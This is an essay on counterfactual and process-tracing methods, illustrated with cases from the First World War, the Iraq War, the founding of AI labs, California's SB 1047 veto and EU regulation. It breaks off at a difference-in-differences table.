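After choosing an antecedent, the analyst must also make assumptions about what else would have changed. Cotenability is the requirement that the antecedent and these assumptions could all hold together. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would also have been able to build railways. Levy notes that laws or political pressure might have blocked railways but not cars. This could answer Elster's objection, but the counterfactual would then be about politics and need different evidence.

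An antecedent can also remove the situation the analyst wants to study. Lebow considers the claim that if Richard Nixon had won the very close election of 1960, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. This seems reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy. But a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If those forces had overthrown Castro, the Soviets would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

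Each step from antecedent to outcome also needs a general principle behind it. Tetlock and Belkin wanted these principles to be well-established laws that correctly predict new cases. Lebow considers that unworkable because the study of international politics has no such laws, and because the most believable antecedents, such as illnesses and accidents, come from outside any theory. Levy accepts more modest generalisations, different theories for different steps, and other evidence such as records of leaders' plans, but he still requires a principle to have consequences that can be checked in the real world. A principle that applies only to the one imagined history just restates the conclusion. If someone argues that AI companies neglect safety when rivals catch up, the same pattern should be visible in other companies and other years.

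These disagreements about standards partly reflect different purposes. Lebow is more interested in using counterfactuals to open minds than to test causes. H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), a published forum on Levy's article, includes the observation that research communities use what looks like the same technique under different rules and for different kinds of contribution. Someone who blames a law or an economic system for real harm is making a causal claim, so the stricter rules should apply.

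Later consequences are also harder to predict. Fearon illustrated this with cellular automata, simple computer models in which each square of a grid changes according to the state of its neighbours. Even with fixed rules, the patterns can be regular over a few steps and very irregular over many. He would therefore trust a counterfactual only over a short period and where the mechanisms are well understood. Levy mentions that some broad trends, like the value of the whole stock market, are an exception because they are easier to predict over long periods than short ones. The falling cost of computing might be another exception. Someone in 2010 could have predicted more confidently that computing would be much cheaper by 2025 than which company would have the best AI model.

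### When history returns to its course

Even if an antecedent changes events at first, something later may bring them back towards their actual course, which is called redirection. Many accounts of the Vietnam War treat the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of escalation. But McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, said that Pleikus were like streetcars, because if you missed one, another would come along shortly. Without the attack at Pleiku, another unpredictable attack might have led to escalation. Levy adds that the United States might also have deliberately provoked an incident, since a government that wants to escalate can look for an occasion.

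An analyst therefore has to ask who would have wanted the original outcome and what they would have done to get it. Lebow faults Ferguson for omitting this step in his argument about a larger German army. France and Russia would have responded, and if each had enlarged its army by half as much as Germany, the German generals would have been in the same position as before.

OpenAI's board faced the same problem in 2023. After it dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and the rest of the staff, and almost all of them threatened to accept. If the board had refused to take him back, many of the same people might have built much the same models at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board overseeing their work. This antecedent requires only a small change to history, but it is far from clear that it would have slowed AI development.

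Sometimes history takes longer to return toward its actual course. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think Spain would almost certainly have conquered England if the Spanish Armada had landed an army in 1588. They also think the less capable Philip III, who succeeded to the Spanish throne ten years later, could not have held England for long.

### Iraq under President Gore

Levy's last rule is to compare a counterfactual with its strongest rival. Frank Harvey does this in his study of the Iraq War, where he compares his claim that Gore would probably have invaded too with the conventional view, which blames the war on George W. Bush and the neoconservatives around him.

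According to Podestà and Madia, Harvey started from the invasion and worked backwards through the decisions of 2002 and 2003 that led to it. Many people took part in these decisions, which had wide support in both parties, and each decision made the next easier to justify. Harvey then asked whether Gore would have chosen differently at any stage. Levy praises the range of evidence Harvey used, including Gore's beliefs and personality, his probable advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence and the likely behaviour of Saddam Hussein. Supporters of the conventional view had said a great deal about Bush's beliefs but had hardly looked at Gore's.

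Harvey's method can make every link in a chain of events look inevitable because it traces the chain backwards from a known result, a weakness that Podestà and Madia partly identify. At some moments, which political scientists call critical junctures, the usual constraints loosen and individual leaders matter more. Gore might have agreed with each step of the campaign against Iraq once it was under way, but he might never have started it.

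Harvey's account also depends on a long chain of decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that Gore had a 90% chance of repeating each of five decisions, given that he had repeated the earlier ones. His chance of repeating all five would be only 59%. The claim that he would probably have agreed at every stage therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than it appears to. Harvey makes a good case that Bush's election was not necessary for the war, but this doesn't show that the election made no difference to the odds of war.

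### Lebow and Schroeder on 1914

Lebow and Schroeder applied counterfactual methods to the First World War and reached opposite conclusions. Lebow argues that the war would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. In his account, several independent chains of events had to come together with a catalyst, and the assassination provided it by making leaders in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg more willing to take risks. Without the assassination, he thinks, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany by 1917 to abandon the Schlieffen Plan, which called for attacking France immediately and turning to Russia afterwards. With a defensive plan, Germany would have had less to gain by striking first, and later crises would have been less dangerous.

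Schroeder worked backwards, asking what changes would have been needed to avoid the war, rather than making one small change and following it forwards. He found the necessary changes too many and too difficult, and concluded that the war was unavoidable. Schroeder (2025), in *Prudence vs Recklessness*, an extract from his collected work on the war's origins, therefore treats who started the crisis as largely settled. In his view, historians still dispute whose aims and decisions lay behind it.

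Levy accepts that Schroeder's approach is as legitimate as Lebow's, but he raises a serious objection to Lebow based on redirection. Lebow's picture of 1917 is plausible, but German leaders could have imagined it too. If they feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, they had good reason to start a war before then, and more reason each year. Princip apparently held a similar view. Tenembaum, who teaches diplomacy at Tel Aviv University, relates that Princip, asked in prison how he felt about so many deaths, replied that Germany would otherwise have found another excuse. Princip had an obvious motive to think so, so his remark is weak evidence about Germany.

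Lebow and Schroeder disagree partly because "no war" is vague, as Levy points out. The assassination may have been necessary for a war in August 1914 even if a great European war was likely at some point before 1920. Lebow would then be right about August 1914, and Schroeder closer to the truth about the longer period. They still disagree about the years after 1914, and Levy suggests starting there, by asking whether the conditions that pushed Germany towards war would have lasted another two or three years. People who argue about whether an AI race was inevitable could use the same distinction. A race that began with ChatGPT in late 2022 may have depended on one company's decision, while a race beginning some time before 2030 may not have.

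### A history without an AI safety movement

The quiet AGI timeline, a fictional history written in 2025, applies counterfactual thinking to AI safety. It challenges the argument that the AI safety movement backfired by drawing attention and money to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman gave that argument some support from inside the industry in 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

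In the story, Yudkowsky never influences the founders of these companies or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried. Its author freely admits that fiction isn't evidence, and offers it as a plausible alternative to the assumption that AI would simply have arrived later and left more time for safety. The argument has roughly six links:

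1. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or anything much like them.
2. Large language models therefore arrive years later, inside companies like Google and Microsoft, which treat them as office software.
3. These companies do little safety training, because nobody has made safety a priority.
4. When the models cause harm, companies add monitoring tools and governments write narrow rules, so people keep using the models more.
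5. Companies discover late how much better larger models are, and cheap, plentiful chips let them catch up very quickly by 2027.
6. By 2028 people have handed control of much of their infrastructure to misaligned systems, and they recognise the danger too late.

The antecedent is not a minimal rewrite of history. Hinton became publicly alarmed in 2023 largely because language models had improved faster than he expected, so removing Yudkowsky would not have removed Hinton's worry. A smaller change would be to suppose that DeepMind's founders never met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky helped establish. This might have delayed or prevented DeepMind, while leaving Hinton, Russell and the rest of the safety movement in place.

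Altman's remark supports the first link, but ambitious founders had other sources of inspiration. Alan Turing had written about thinking machines in 1950, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil was publishing popular forecasts of human-level AI. Somebody might well have started a company to build human-level AI without hearing of Yudkowsky.

The third link is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned about safety, published an influential method for training AI on human preferences. Companies without such researchers would still have had a commercial reason to develop it. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. Research on whether models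 might deceive their developers has less obvious commercial value, so it would probably have been set back more.

The fourth link is easy to believe because real companies have usually patched faults and carried on. But since it resembles what actually happened, it does little to explain why the imagined history would end worse.

The mechanism in the fifth link is sound, since a late start, like a cap on training runs, can lead to a sudden jump if the hardware already exists. But the story supplies the hardware through a separate change to history. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic after production problems and pressure from European competition authorities. This licensing has no clear connection with the absence of a safety movement. Without it, companies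 that suddenly wanted enormous numbers of chips would have had to wait for them, as they have in reality. There is also a problem of cotenability, since AI companies have paid for much of the recent expansion in chip production. The story relies on other customers, such as cryptocurrency miners, to pay for it instead.

The last link seems the weakest because it comes some eighteen years after the first changes and requires almost everyone to ignore the danger while the models become extremely capable. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue purposes different from our own, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. People who used very capable models could have rediscovered these warnings or, like Hinton, reached similar conclusions from what they saw. A safety movement might therefore still have started, but later.

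### Adding up the links

Suppose, generously, that each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Lebow gives a more extreme case, in which Mozart lives to 65 and develops a new artistic style that restrains nationalism and so prevents the world wars. With eight steps at 50% each, the chance of that outcome is below 0.5%.

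These low figures don't by themselves refute a counterfactual. Lebow observes that they mean only that an antecedent is unlikely to produce one specific world at any distance in time, and that the actual course of events would have looked just as improbable in advance. He therefore asks researchers to say whether they are predicting a particular world, a set of worlds with something in common, or any world other than the real one.

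The quiet AGI timeline describes a particular world, but its conclusion, that AI would have been less safe without the movement, covers a whole set of them. Other routes to that conclusion have to go back into the calculation. Perhaps somebody without any interest in safety would have founded a company like DeepMind, in which case the first link fails and AI could still be less safe. If *q* is the chance of less safe AI when at least one link fails, the total probability is:

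0.26 + 0.74 × *q*

The total is about 41% if *q* is 20% and about 63% if *q* is 50%. The six-link story accounts for the same 26 points in both cases, so whether the conclusion is more likely than not depends on the routes the story leaves out.

In a simpler alternative to the quiet timeline, the world without the movement looks much like ours, except that AI is perhaps six months to a year behind and there is less research on alignment. This alternative requires fewer steps and no extra event in the chip industry. Both timelines include less alignment research, which makes that part of the argument fairly credible. On the scale of strength set out earlier, it could reach "more likely than not" or better, while the sudden and disastrous ending remains only possible.

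### Would someone else have built it?

The second link is the claim that without DeepMind and OpenAI, large language models would have arrived years later. The usual reply is that someone else would have built them anyway. We can test this claim about redirection by looking at cases where separate groups made the same invention at about the same time. If a second group was about to publish the same thing, removing the first would have made little difference.

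The variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and can then generate new examples, is a well-documented case of independent discovery in machine learning. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, released their paper on it on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, released essentially the same method less than four weeks later. Kingma and Welling acknowledged in a later version of their paper that the DeepMind group had worked independently. The method would still have appeared when it did if DeepMind had never existed, and would probably have appeared only weeks later without the Amsterdam paper.

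The evidence about large language models is weaker, because later builders had seen earlier ones succeed. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable parameters, in May 2020. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver each announced a slightly larger model about a year later. Both had read about GPT-3 by then, so their models show how quickly others could copy it, not when they would have tried to build such a model on their own. Microsoft provides somewhat better evidence. It announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, before GPT-3, so at least one other large company was already building large models. But Microsoft had seen GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and had invested in OpenAI that same year.

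In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which all these models depend. Large language models would therefore probably have arrived without OpenAI, quite possibly a year or two later. For a longer delay, Google and others would have had to ignore a promising approach that they had partly invented.

One example of such neglect is backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a neural network during training, which several people invented independently. Paul Werbos described its use for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986. A historian who removed the 1986 paper could point to Werbos, and to others who found the method in the 1980s, as proof that the idea would have existed anyway, but Werbos's thesis had existed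 for twelve years without making neural networks popular.

The same gap can exist between building a model and releasing it. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but made it available only in limited trials. It opened a public chatbot based on LaMDA in March 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, Google might have had the same technology on the same date but released it to the public much later.

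## Weighing evidence from inside the case

If historians found a 2021 memo in which Google planned to keep its chatbot private until a rival released one, it would be easier to believe that the public would have waited much longer for a chatbot without OpenAI.

Process tracing tests a causal claim against the sequence of evidence inside one case. The analyst writes down at least two rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts about documents, timing and decisions, and only then checks the record. An analyst who reads the record first can usually persuade themselves that their preferred hypothesis predicted it.

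In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He may have vetoed it because he thought it was badly designed, or because technology companies opposed it. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, did staunchly oppose it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

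The veto message does little to show whether Newsom disliked the bill's design or gave in to the companies. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objects that the bill covers only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones may prove just as dangerous, and that it ignores whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. A governor who disliked the design would raise these objections, but so would one who had given in and needed a respectable reason.

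Newsom's later decisions are more revealing. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the focus on large models and lightened the duties. A California Assembly committee called it narrower than its predecessor and described a "light-touch approach" to the largest developers. If the focus on large models had been his main objection to the earlier bill, we would expect him to want the next one to cover smaller models. His signing SB 53 therefore favours the company hypothesis, but only slightly, because he had taken advice in the meantime that may have changed his mind about size. On the day of the veto he announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

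### Four tests and one rule

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose Newsom had a 60% chance of signing a bill like SB 53 if company pressure explains the veto, and a 30% chance if the design explains it. His signature then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of company pressure. Evidence with a ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis.

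Failing to find evidence has a ratio too. If *p* is the probability of finding the evidence when the hypothesis is true and *q* is the probability when it is false, the ratio is *p*/*q* for finding it and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) for not finding it. Political scientists use these two ratios to distinguish four tests. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column shows how the probability of a hypothesis changes from a starting value of 50%.

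| Test | *p* | *q* | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% or 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 61% or 11% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 | 95% or 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 | 95% or 5% |

In a murder inquiry, a suspect's motive is a straw in the wind, since many innocent people have motives too. Presence in the right city is a hoop test. Musgrave's *Counterfactuals and Policy Interventions* gives the example of a victim's partner who was in Milwaukee, which almost clears him, whereas being in the right city would have proved very little. Catching the suspect with a smoking gun is close to proof, but the lack of one hardly helps the defence, because most murderers avoid being caught that way. Clear film from a camera that covered the whole room would be doubly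 decisive, because it would either convict or clear the suspect.

These names mark regions on a continuous scale, and real evidence often falls between them. Bayes' rule works anywhere on the scale:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. If someone gave the company hypothesis a 50% chance and accepted the ratio of 2 for SB 53, the odds would rise from 1 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. With several pieces of evidence, one multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn, provided each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted.

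### Would SB 1047 have slowed AI releases?

It is harder to establish what SB 1047 would have done than why Newsom vetoed it, because the veto happened and the bill never took effect. The question about the bill therefore needs a precise hypothesis. The one used here is that if Newsom had signed the bill in September 2024, the leading American companies would have released their most advanced models of 2025 at least a month later, on average, than they did. The rival hypothesis is that the average delay would have been shorter than a month, that there would have been no delay, or that the models would have come out earlier.

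The bill, which is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

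None of this required a company to wait for the state's permission. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, developers would have sent their first statement of compliance within 30 days after making a model available. The most likely source of delay was the phrase "unreasonable risk", which cautious lawyers might have wanted weeks to consider. But the commentator thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill required only reasonable care, which is already the default standard in common law.

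xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would have been well above the law's threshold, but a company could have avoided the law by keeping a model just below that threshold. That might have made the model weaker without delaying its release, so a study of release dates would miss the effect.

The leading companies already did much of what SB 1047 required. Anthropic published a policy on testing for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. That month, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said it asked large labs to do what they had already committed to doing. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the published policies support his claim. The support is weaker for Meta and xAI, which had promised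 policies but not yet published them when Newsom vetoed the bill.

The companies disagreed about the bill itself. OpenAI warned in an August 2024 letter that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic wrote the same month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The dates of these statements matter because the bill kept changing. In June a California Assembly committee was still proposing to start outside audits in 2028, so anyone who criticised the bill that month was responding to an earlier version.

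The last piece of evidence is SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In the first half of that year, new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index came four to seven weeks apart, so the law did not halt releases. But nobody knows how often records would have come without it. SB 53 is also much weaker than SB 1047, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but the committee noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for their safety plans. A later California Assembly analysis describes further narrowing, including lighter reporting for developers that make less than $500 million. A company that could easily comply with SB 53 might still have struggled with SB 1047's ban.

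### Putting numbers on the clues

The probabilities in this table are illustrative guesses. "Delay" means an average delay of at least a month.

| Clue | Probability if delay | Probability if no such delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill had no licence or waiting period | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Leading companies already had similar policies | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI opposed the bill | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
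| Anthropic gave it cautious support | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Records kept coming quickly under SB 53 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's opposition resembles a hoop test. We would expect OpenAI to object if the bill was going to delay its models by a month, but it might also have objected to the legal liability or the precedent. Anthropic's support has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because the company presents itself as unusually careful and might have accepted some delay.

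Multiplying the ratios gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.288. Someone who began at 50%, with odds of 1, would end at 0.288/1.288, or about 22%. On these numbers SB 1047 would probably not have delayed releases by a month.

That result depends on how one reads the evidence, and OpenAI's letter is open to very different readings. A reader who thinks that OpenAI knew its own schedule and reported it honestly might put the chance of opposition without a real delay at 30% instead of 60%, which raises the ratio to 3 and the final probability to 37%. A cynic who thinks that OpenAI would have fought any such bill would use a ratio of 1 and end at 16%. The bill's text is just as debatable. If vague legal duties delay products as often as licences do, the first ratio should be 1 instead of 0.5, which also gives 37%. Someone who made this change and also trusted OpenAI's letter would reach 54%,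 which would reverse the conclusion.

The conclusion also depends on the starting point. With the original ratios, a person who began at 20% would end at 7% and a person who began at 80% would end at 54%, so the evidence is too weak to make them agree.

Another common error is to count the same evidence twice. Gluck and the Los Angeles Times both reported Silicon Valley's opposition. An analyst who gave each article its own ratio of 1.5 would raise the result from 22% to 30%, though the second article adds almost no evidence about the bill's effects. The veto message may not be independent support for OpenAI's warning either. Newsom worried in it about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but companies had spent months making this argument to his office, and he may have been repeating it.

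Two of the clues in the table also overlap. The leading companies may have found SB 53 easy to comply with because they already had safety policies, in which case the final ratio of 0.8 partly counts the same evidence as the earlier 0.6. If the final clue adds nothing new, its ratio should be 1, and the result is 26%.

The table has no smoking gun, such as an internal schedule from August 2024 that moves a release from March to May if Newsom signs. This absence is very weak evidence against a delay, because companies seldom let outsiders see their schedules. If such a document had only a 2% chance of becoming public if the delay was real, and would never have existed otherwise, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.98.

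Some scholars doubt that the arithmetic is worth doing, since every input is debatable. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, concede that nobody can specify these probabilities unambiguously, but they think the numbers help locate disagreements. That seems right here, and the 22% itself deserves much less attention than the disagreements behind it. Two people could argue for years in general terms about whether SB 1047 would have "stifled innovation". If they fill in the table, they may discover that they disagree only about OpenAI's letter, and then they can look for evidence about how OpenAI's past warnings turned out.

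### Evidence about a world that did not happen

A more basic objection to process tracing is that all its evidence comes from what actually happened, while a causal claim is about what would have happened without the cause. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) recounts how the philosopher Rosa Runhardt raised this objection in 2015 against Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War. Bakke argued that foreign fighters who came to Chechnya caused rebels there to adopt radical tactics such as suicide bombing. She showed that schools and training camps appeared after the fighters arrived and before the tactics changed. Runhardt replied that this establishes a sequence of events, and that showing the camps *caused* the change would require evidence of what would have happened without them. She thought such evidence could come from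 similar wars that foreign fighters did not join.

Wang accepts that there is a problem but disagrees that only other cases can solve it. Similar wars are hard to find. More importantly, different causes tend to produce different versions of an outcome, so the details of what happened can count for or against a particular cause.

His main example is Vesla Weaver's study of the harsh crime laws that Congress passed between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a way to regain control. Her rivals were that Congress was responding to rising crime, or to white voters' resentment. Wang picks out details that fit Weaver's account better:

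- **Content:** In 1968 conservatives changed a programme of police grants so that the money went to state governments instead of directly to cities, where liberal and Black officials often had more influence. Angry voters would hardly have demanded such a technical change.
- **Timing:** Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before these politicians made it a priority, and the public didn't rank it highly until 1966, after the first proposals.
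- **People:** The politicians behind the laws had earlier led the opposition to civil rights.

This is a good answer for Weaver's case, but it is less help with SB 1047. Weaver could examine laws that Congress passed, whereas SB 1047 never took effect, so it delayed no releases whose timing or content anyone could inspect. We could instead treat the veto as the cause, but a veto mostly leaves companies to carry on with their existing plans, and people who do that leave little evidence of why.

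Even a clear trace can mislead, because the same outcome might have come about another way. Wang discusses this as the problem of preemption. Suppose an OpenAI memo said, "We can ship in March because the governor vetoed the bill." The veto would have played a part in the March release. But if the bill had become law, OpenAI might have hired more testers and still shipped in March.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright goes further than Wang in defending single cases. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case* (2022), she argues that causal conclusions don't need a comparison. Juries convict people without studying an otherwise identical case in which the defendant stayed at home, and investigators concluded that a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger without launching a second shuttle for comparison.

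She divides the evidence for a cause into indirect evidence, which rules out other explanations, and four direct kinds. She illustrates the direct kinds with someone who swallows poison, takes a drug that causes vomiting, and survives. The size and timing of the effect should fit the cause, so the patient should suffer only as much as the remaining poison would explain. The cause should leave side effects, such as poison in the vomit. The expected intermediate step, vomiting, should occur. The conditions the drug needs to work should also be present, which here means the patient took it before absorbing too much poison.

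Cartwright calls these conditions support factors, and they connect her account to the missing outcome. She writes the causal possibilities for one case as an equation, which in simplified form is:

O = αT + W

O is the outcome, T is the cause (1 if present, 0 if absent), W is the contribution of everything that works independently of T, and α is how much T adds given the support factors in this case. If we can learn α, we can work out the outcome for either value of T, including the value that did not occur.

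Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would release a model in week 20 without SB 1047, so W is 20. The bill requires six weeks of testing, and the company already planned four. If the company can do the other two weeks of testing while it prepares its data centres for launch, α is 0 and the law causes no delay. If it has to finish testing first, α is 2 and the release moves to week 22. An analyst could learn which is true from actual test plans and engineers' calendars. Cartwright would repeat the exercise for every link in the chain: whether the courts would have let the law stand, whether the model would have exceeded the threshold, and whether the extra testing would have held up the release.

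This answers Runhardt's objection in principle, since facts about the actual case can be evidence about the alternative one. But using them this way also requires general knowledge about how things work, much of which comes from other cases. Cartwright describes case studies as combining local knowledge with knowledge that applies more widely. In 1996, for example, California cut class sizes after an experiment in Tennessee had shown that smaller classes helped children learn, but test results did not improve across the state. In her deliberately simplified account, smaller classes do help, but California lacked the spare teachers and classrooms that Tennessee had. Local evidence would have revealed the shortage, but the knowledge that poor teaching and poor classrooms hold children back had to come from elsewhere.

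Podestà and Madia reach a similar view from political science. They think it is problematic to construct a counterfactual from process tracing alone, and that theory has to supply the rest. Musgrave describes a study by Daniel Solomon that did this for American policy in Syria. Solomon used accounts of the debate inside the Obama administration to establish what supporters of arming the rebels had expected, then used research on other civil wars to judge whether they were right. He concluded that earlier and greater support would most likely have led to more atrocities.

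For SB 1047, our general knowledge is weaker than our knowledge of the case itself. The bill's text and the companies' policies are public, but we would have to look at other laws and other industries to learn how much a vague legal duty delays a software release.

### Bounds on an average effect

The SB 1047 calculation ended with a guess about one missing outcome. In *Qualitative Imputation of Missing Potential Outcomes*, Coppock and Kaur work out how much such guesses add when there are many cases. They leave open whether a researcher should make each guess by process tracing or some other method, and ask what is still unknown afterwards.

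Take an outcome that either happens (1) or doesn't (0). The effect of a cause in any one case is then −1, 0 or 1, and before anyone has collected data the average effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Once researchers observe what happened, they know one of the two potential outcomes in every case, which cuts the width of the range from 2 to 1. It always stays at 1, however many cases they observe, because the other half of the outcomes is still missing. Filling in a missing outcome narrows the range by 1/N, where N is the number of cases. If U outcomes remain missing, then:

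width of the range = U/N

Coppock and Kaur illustrate this with ten imaginary cases. Seven had the cause, and the outcome happened in four of them. Three did not have the cause, and it happened in one. For the highest possible average effect, assume that the outcome would have happened in all three cases without the cause if they had had it, and in none of the seven others if they had lacked it. The average is then 7/10 − 1/10 = 0.6. The opposite assumptions give 4/10 − 8/10 = −0.4. The range shrinks as a researcher studies the cases and fills in what would have happened:

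| Missing outcomes filled in | Lowest average effect | Highest average effect | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 of 10 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Coppock and Kaur then applied the method to 63 transitions to democracy, eight of which included a truth commission, an official inquiry into past abuses. The outcome was a return to authoritarian rule within ten years. They felt able to judge what would have happened otherwise in 31 cases and left the other 32 blank. The average effect therefore lay between −0.02 and 0.49, a range with a width of 32/63, or about 0.51. On average, truth commissions might have made a return to authoritarian rule much more likely or slightly less likely. They point out that this is different from finding no effect, because the width of the range comes from the outcomes left blank.

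The range is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Coppock and Kaur judged that South Africa had an 80% chance of returning to authoritarian rule without its commission, but their data file recorded 20%. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the article, fixing this one entry changed the estimated average effect in the eight transitions with commissions from −15 to −22.5 percentage points. The range for all 63 transitions hardly changed.

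With one case (N = 1), the formula gives a range with a width of 1 until someone fills in the missing outcome, and a width of 0 afterwards. For SB 1047, let the outcome be 1 if the companies released their 2025 models at least a month later than they actually did, and 0 otherwise. Under the veto, the outcome is 0 by definition. If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have been 0 or 1, so the effect lies between 0 and 1. Any narrower conclusion depends on the analyst's judgement. An analyst who commits to a guess about the missing outcome reduces the range to a single value without learning anything new about the world.

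A guess in the form of a probability can be just as deceptive. If we enter the 22% from the earlier calculation, both ends of the range become 0.22, which makes the result look exact. Coppock and Kaur guard against this by also reporting a 95% interval that reflects the uncertainty of the guesses. Here that interval runs from 0 to 1, the full original range. They also point out that even guessing 50% implies more knowledge than leaving the outcome blank.

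An analyst could raise N by splitting the case into ten important models released in 2025 and asking whether SB 1047 would have delayed each by a month. The answer would be easy to fill in for models well below the bill's threshold. If the analyst could judge six of the ten, the width would fall to 0.4. But the method assumes no spillovers between cases, and AI companies watch each other's releases closely. If the law had held up a model from OpenAI, Google might have rushed to take advantage, or felt less pressure and taken longer over its own. Jurisdictions are more independent of each other than models are, although companies that sell the same model everywhere connect them too.

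## Comparing regulatory regimes

Some gaps between Europe and the United States are older than the AI Act, so someone who simply compared the two would wrongly blame the law for them. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, report that American spending on research and development was already 0.82 percentage points of GDP higher than the EU's in 2005, sixteen years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

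They also tried to divide the R&D gap among its possible causes, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They attribute 51% of it to Europe's fragmented capital markets, 48% to its mix of industries and 34% to lower public spending on research. Regulation accounts for 1.7%, with a margin of error that includes zero. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the causes overlap.)

The 1.7% figure is weaker evidence about the AI Act than it seems. The calculation measures regulation with an OECD index of general product-market rules, which was not designed to capture AI law. It also holds venture capital and the mix of industries constant, so if strict rules drove investors away, it would attribute the damage to venture capital. Still, it shows how much else differs between Europe and the United States.

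### Difference-in-differences

Since the gap existed before the law, it makes more sense to ask whether it changed afterwards. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the place with the law and subtracts the change in a place without it:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

Any difference between the two places that stays the same over time cancels out, as Tomić and Dragičević's figures for R&D as a share of GDP illustrate.

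| | 2015–17 | 2018–20 | 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1.98% | 2.13% | 2.22% |
| United States | 2.78% | 3.21% | 3.55% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

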